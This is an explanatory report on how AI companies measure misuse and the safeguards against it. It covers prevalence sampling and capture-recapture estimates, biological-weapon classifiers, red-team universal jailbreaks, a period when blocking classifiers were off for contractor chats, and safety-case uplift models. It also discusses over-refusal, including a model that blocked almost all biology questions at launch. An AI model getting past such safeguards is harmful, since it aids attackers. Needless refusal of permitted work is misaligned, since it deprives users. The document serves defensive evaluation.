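If a company reviews 10,000 users and finds no one planning violence, the true share could still be as high as 0.03%. On a service with 1.2 billion users, that would be 360,000 people. To lower this upper bound to one in a million, the company would have to review three million users without finding a case. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case they see, and if they miss half, the upper bound doubles.

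Meta reports some figures as upper bounds for this kind of reason. It said that terrorist propaganda made up "at most 0.05%" of views on Facebook in late 2021. A simple random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would justify that statement, so the true prevalence could be anywhere from almost zero to one view in 2,000.

A company can estimate prevalence more precisely from the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious items more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that does this every day for a platform's views. An AI model labels the sample, and human labels serve as a check on the model.

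For example, suppose that software rates 10,000 of one million conversations as risky. Reviewers read 1,000 of the risky ones, so each stands for 10 conversations, and 1,000 of the other 990,000, so each stands for 990. They find 200 violations in the first sample and one in the second. The estimated total is 200 × 10 + 1 × 990 = 2,990, or about 0.3% of conversations. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have contained about six violations.

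The one violation in the low-risk group accounts for a third of that estimate. Because there is only one such case, the real total could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 7,500. The company would therefore learn most by reading more of the conversations its software rates low-risk, and it would also find out what the software misses.

### Estimating the total from two channels

For harms too rare even for that, a company can compare the cases found by two different methods, as in the earlier example of leads from Meta to OpenAI. The overlap gives an estimate of both recall and the total number of cases. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

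Suppose a classifier finds 400 accounts that are running scams, tips from outside the company identify 100, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The classifier had found 20 of the 100 accounts in the tips, a recall of 20%. If 400 accounts are 20% of the total, the total is 2,000. With n₁ and n₂ for the number found by each channel and m for the overlap:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 100 / 20 = 2,000

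The company knows of 480 different accounts, so both channels have missed about 1,520 others. Because the overlap is only 20 accounts, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 1,400 to 3,000. The company also needs to confirm the cases before making the estimate. If 100 of the classifier's 400 accounts turned out to be innocent and the overlap stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 1,500.

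The formula assumes that the two channels are independent, meaning that being found by one doesn't change an account's chance of being found by the other. In practice, careless scammers are easier for both channels to find. The table below shows the results for the same two channels when there are 1,000 careless accounts and 4,000 careful ones.

| Type of account | Real total | Classifier finds | Tips identify | On both lists |
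|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,000 | 320 | 60 | about 19 |
| Careful | 4,000 | 80 | 40 | about 1 |
| All | 5,000 | 400 | 100 | 20 |

The company sees only the numbers found, which are the same as before, so it again estimates 2,000 accounts and a recall of 20%. There are actually 5,000 accounts, so recall is 8%. Both channels mostly find careless scammers, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the formula underestimate the total.

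If the company could tell the two types apart, it could apply the formula to each separately and add the results. But the estimate for careful scammers would depend on an overlap of about one account, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. The total would also still leave out any accounts that neither channel can detect, perhaps because they use a language that neither covers.

The estimated total can also be too high if the classifier mostly finds romance scams and the tips come from banks that mostly see investment fraud, because few accounts will appear on both lists. A company should therefore check what kinds of accounts each channel finds before publishing an estimate. If both mostly find the same kinds, it can treat 2,000 as a likely minimum for the number of scam accounts and 20% as a likely maximum for its recall.

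## Safeguards against biological weapons misuse: evidence before any harm occurs

A company can estimate how many scams it misses because there are many to count. It can't use the same method to measure how well it stops its chatbot from helping someone build a biological weapon, because it hopes there will never be a case, and the first one could kill thousands of people.

A few years is too short to judge protection against rare attacks, as with the NSA's phone records. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards would contribute to one attack every 20 years on average, and good safeguards would cut that to one every 200 years. The chance of five years without an attack is about 78% in the first case and 98% in the second, so five years without an attack would barely help a company tell whether its safeguards worked. It would have to run the chatbot without safeguards for 60 years to have a 95%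 chance of seeing an attack.

Attempts to misuse AI for biological weapons are more common than biological attacks. Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A company needs tests to find out which attempts it misses.

### Refusals, classifiers and account reviews

AI companies use several layers of protection against biological misuse. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run classifiers that check users' requests and the model's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier flags messages about sensitive topics and a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the reply. OpenAI may review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly trigger these checks.

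OpenAI worries more about repeated help than about a single dangerous answer, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored advice at many steps. If so, frequent refusals and bans would slow an attacker down even if some requests got through. OpenAI calls this a hypothesis, and it becomes less reliable as models can do more in one answer.

When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers it instead. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then narrowed the classifier, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced switches to the less capable model by about 85%.

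Both companies also loosen the restrictions for scientists they have vetted. The safeguards therefore depend partly on the vetting, which a test of the classifiers doesn't cover.

### What the test scores leave out

In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a test set. The cases, which experts checked, came from real conversations, OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI wanted to cover but hadn't observed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of its high-risk prompts, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

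| Tester and model | What the test counted | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | High-risk biology cases the monitor caught | 94.8% | Methods that neither OpenAI nor its experts thought of |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Key prompts caught in six tasks about new kinds of threat | 93.5% | Threats unlike those in the tasks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Safe replies to severe biology requests | 99.8% | The monitor and account reviews |
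| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | High-risk prompts refused | 66% | How dangerous the other answers were |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Fall in biology questions sent to a weaker model | About 85% | The share of harmful requests caught |

The gap between 94.8% and 66% could arise without either tester making a mistake. SecureBio may want models to refuse some requests that OpenAI's policy allows, and an answer that counts as a failure in SecureBio's test may contain little of use to an attacker. OpenAI's set may also favour its own monitor, because it includes some cases its investigators had already found. As with planted test cases, neither figure measures recall for real attackers.

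OpenAI's more detailed results show why it can be misleading to assume that layers of safeguards fail independently. The monitor caught 87.7% of the dangerous prompts and 89.7% of the dangerous outputs. If the overall score counts a case as caught when either check flags it, two independent checks would together miss about 1.3% of cases. They actually missed 5.2%, four times as many, presumably because cases that are hard for one check are often hard for the other. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce this kind of overlap, but to show that this works, it would need to publish how often all the layers fail on the same case.

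OpenAI reports the monitor's recall but not its false alarm rate. SecureBio tested how often models refused both dangerous and harmless requests. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Anthropic has published more about the false alarms. It deliberately sets its biology classifier to block some requests that are very probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. After narrowing that margin, it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve medicine or weapons). It didn't give recall before and after the change, so readers can't tell whether the 85% reduction let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the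 model keeps the same biological safeguards. They matter more than they would for a weaker model because the underlying model could, in Anthropic's judgment, meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon.

A test set can't show whether a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on the contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Contractors may be much less likely than the public to want a weapon, so this gap may have caused no harm. But a classifier with 95% recall that runs on only 90% of dangerous conversations catches 85.5% of them. A company can look for such gaps by sending harmless test messages through every route into its models and checking that the classifier records them, which is a simpler version of the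 covert tests at airports.

### How long does an expert need?

A fixed list of prompts can't adapt when a model refuses, so companies also pay experts to look for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The most serious discovery is a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for many different requests. The time an expert needs to find one roughly measures how much the safeguards would slow an attacker.

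Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI had given the institute's testers the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback, which real attackers don't get. OpenAI worked to fix these weaknesses, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. In its account of the tests, OpenAI gives no comparable time for biology requests.

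Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't state how many hours they spent testing. Finding none in 2,000 hours would be much stronger evidence than finding none in 20.

### The UK principles

The UK institute published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* in February 2025. It sets out five steps for a developer:

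1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence of how well they work, including from red teams.
4. Plan how to keep testing them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first step alone would make most of the figures above more informative, because "94.8% recall" means little until the developer specifies which attackers it is trying to stop. The fifth step requires an argument connecting the scores to a decision to release the model, and none of the system card figures provides one on its own.

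Engineers in other industries call such an argument a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two safety cases for misuse, one arguing that the model isn't capable enough to help an attacker and the other that safeguards prevent attackers from using the capability. A developer can make only the second argument for a model like Claude Fable 5.1.

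### A safety case from effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind of argument for an imaginary developer. It considers only novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend at least two weeks on an attempt.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps to making a biological weapon. A red team then tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer records how long each request takes. The developer also grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give).

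The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to test anything else. When testers do something that would normally get them banned, the developer lets them continue but adds the time a real user would need to get a new account. It pays bonuses for success and picks testers who own no shares in the company. It wants testers to be better at the task than real novices, so that any error in the results overstates the danger.

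These times go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The expected harm per year is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the harm from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates R for a world without its AI model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds, and the developer releases the model only if that harm is below a threshold set in advance.

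The red team's results affect p(t). If a novice needs three months to make a given amount of progress with the unprotected model, and another three to get past the safeguards, the same progress takes six months, and some people will give up before then.

### One run with invented numbers

Suppose 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and the safeguards double the time any work with the model takes. Someone willing to spend 12 months then gets only as far as they would have in six months without the safeguards.

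| Time the person will spend | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 1 | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |

Multiplying and adding gives 0.01 successful attacks a year without AI, 0.09 with the unprotected model and 0.02 with the protected one. If an attack kills 1,000 people on average, the unprotected model adds 80 expected deaths a year and the protected one adds 10. With a threshold of 20 added expected deaths a year, the company could release only the protected model.

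Half of those ten deaths come from the one person in 20 who is willing to spend a year. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people are unusually persistent, and experts answering a survey can only guess at that.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | New value | Deaths added per year | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 10 | – |
| Extra time caused by safeguards | 50% instead of 100% | 30 | Red-team tests |
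| Attempts a year | 200 instead of 20 | 100 | Expert judgement |
| Deaths per attack | 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 100 | Expert judgement |

(The second row assumes that the chance of success with the unprotected model is 0.4% after four months and 2% after eight.)

The red team's result matters, since a 50% delay would put the model over the threshold. But it is the only input in the table that the company can measure directly. If the experts' figures for attempts and deaths could each be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths a year. Even if every other input were right, 41 attempts a year instead of 20 would put the model over the threshold.

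### Is the number worse than no number?

The main objection to such an estimate is that "10 deaths a year" looks like a measurement but is based mostly on guesses. A board that sees 10 beside a threshold of 20 may feel reassured, although the plausible range extends to 1,000. A company that wants to release a model can also adjust the least certain input until the estimate is acceptable, and nobody could prove the new value wrong.

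The structure of the model may also be wrong. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and accept that some are false, though they argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which would be false if the first successful attacker published instructions. Another is that AI affects the risk only by saving time, which would understate the danger if a model let novices do something they could never do alone, however long they tried.

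A safety case limited to novices has a larger gap, which is that it leaves out state programs and other well-resourced groups. Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards could significantly help such actors. The safety case could therefore be sound and still fail to cover the attackers most likely to succeed. It would also fail to cover a novice who uses an open-weight model instead.

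In reply, Clymer and colleagues call their own version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A company that releases a model without a calculation is still making assumptions about how many attackers there will be and how long they will persist. If the company writes those numbers down, an outsider can replace any they disagree with and see whether the decision changes.

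The model is also more reliable for comparisons than for totals. In the example, the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the added risk, whether there are 20 attempts a year or 200 and whether an attack kills 1,000 people or 10,000. That fraction does depend on the chances of success and on how long people persist. A company could reasonably use such a model to choose between two classifiers or decide what to study next, even if it can't tell whether the true figure is 10 deaths or 100.

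Comparing the total with a threshold makes sense only if the margin is wide. To stay under 20 deaths even if attempts and deaths per attack were both ten times higher than expected, the company would need an estimate of 0.2 or less. Clymer and colleagues warn that very cautious estimates can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Fable 5's users bore a similar burden when Anthropic blocked nearly all their biology questions at launch, including ones about lab results and symptoms.

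A safety case also needs updating, because one newly discovered weakness can invalidate months of red-team results. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the threshold. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to make progress, so the developer can respond in time. They leave open how to respond quickly enough if a more capable model let someone cause mass harm within days.

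### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. The framework must cover how they use outside parties to assess whether the safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

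SB 53 doesn't set a minimum recall or require an independent audit. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it makes little use of outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore break the law by falsely claiming 95% recall, even though accurately reporting 60% might be legal.

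The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must test how well their safeguards work and whether people could get around them. They must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report justifying their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. They need independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

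The AI Office can demand documents. If they aren't sufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. It could therefore ask for information that the system cards omit, such as the hours spent by red teams, the cases that every layer of safeguards missed and the guesses behind any estimate of expected harm. Under the code, the company proposes what level of risk is acceptable, so the office would also have to judge whether that level is reasonable.

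OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May for meeting both sets of rules, and Anthropic has one too. Much of the evidence will stay confidential. OpenAI's system cards summarise an internal report on its safeguards and leave out details that might help attackers.

Voluntary checks have been patchy. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted that the Trust hadn't done so for the August 2026 report. OpenAI has announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors and safeguards against biological threats.
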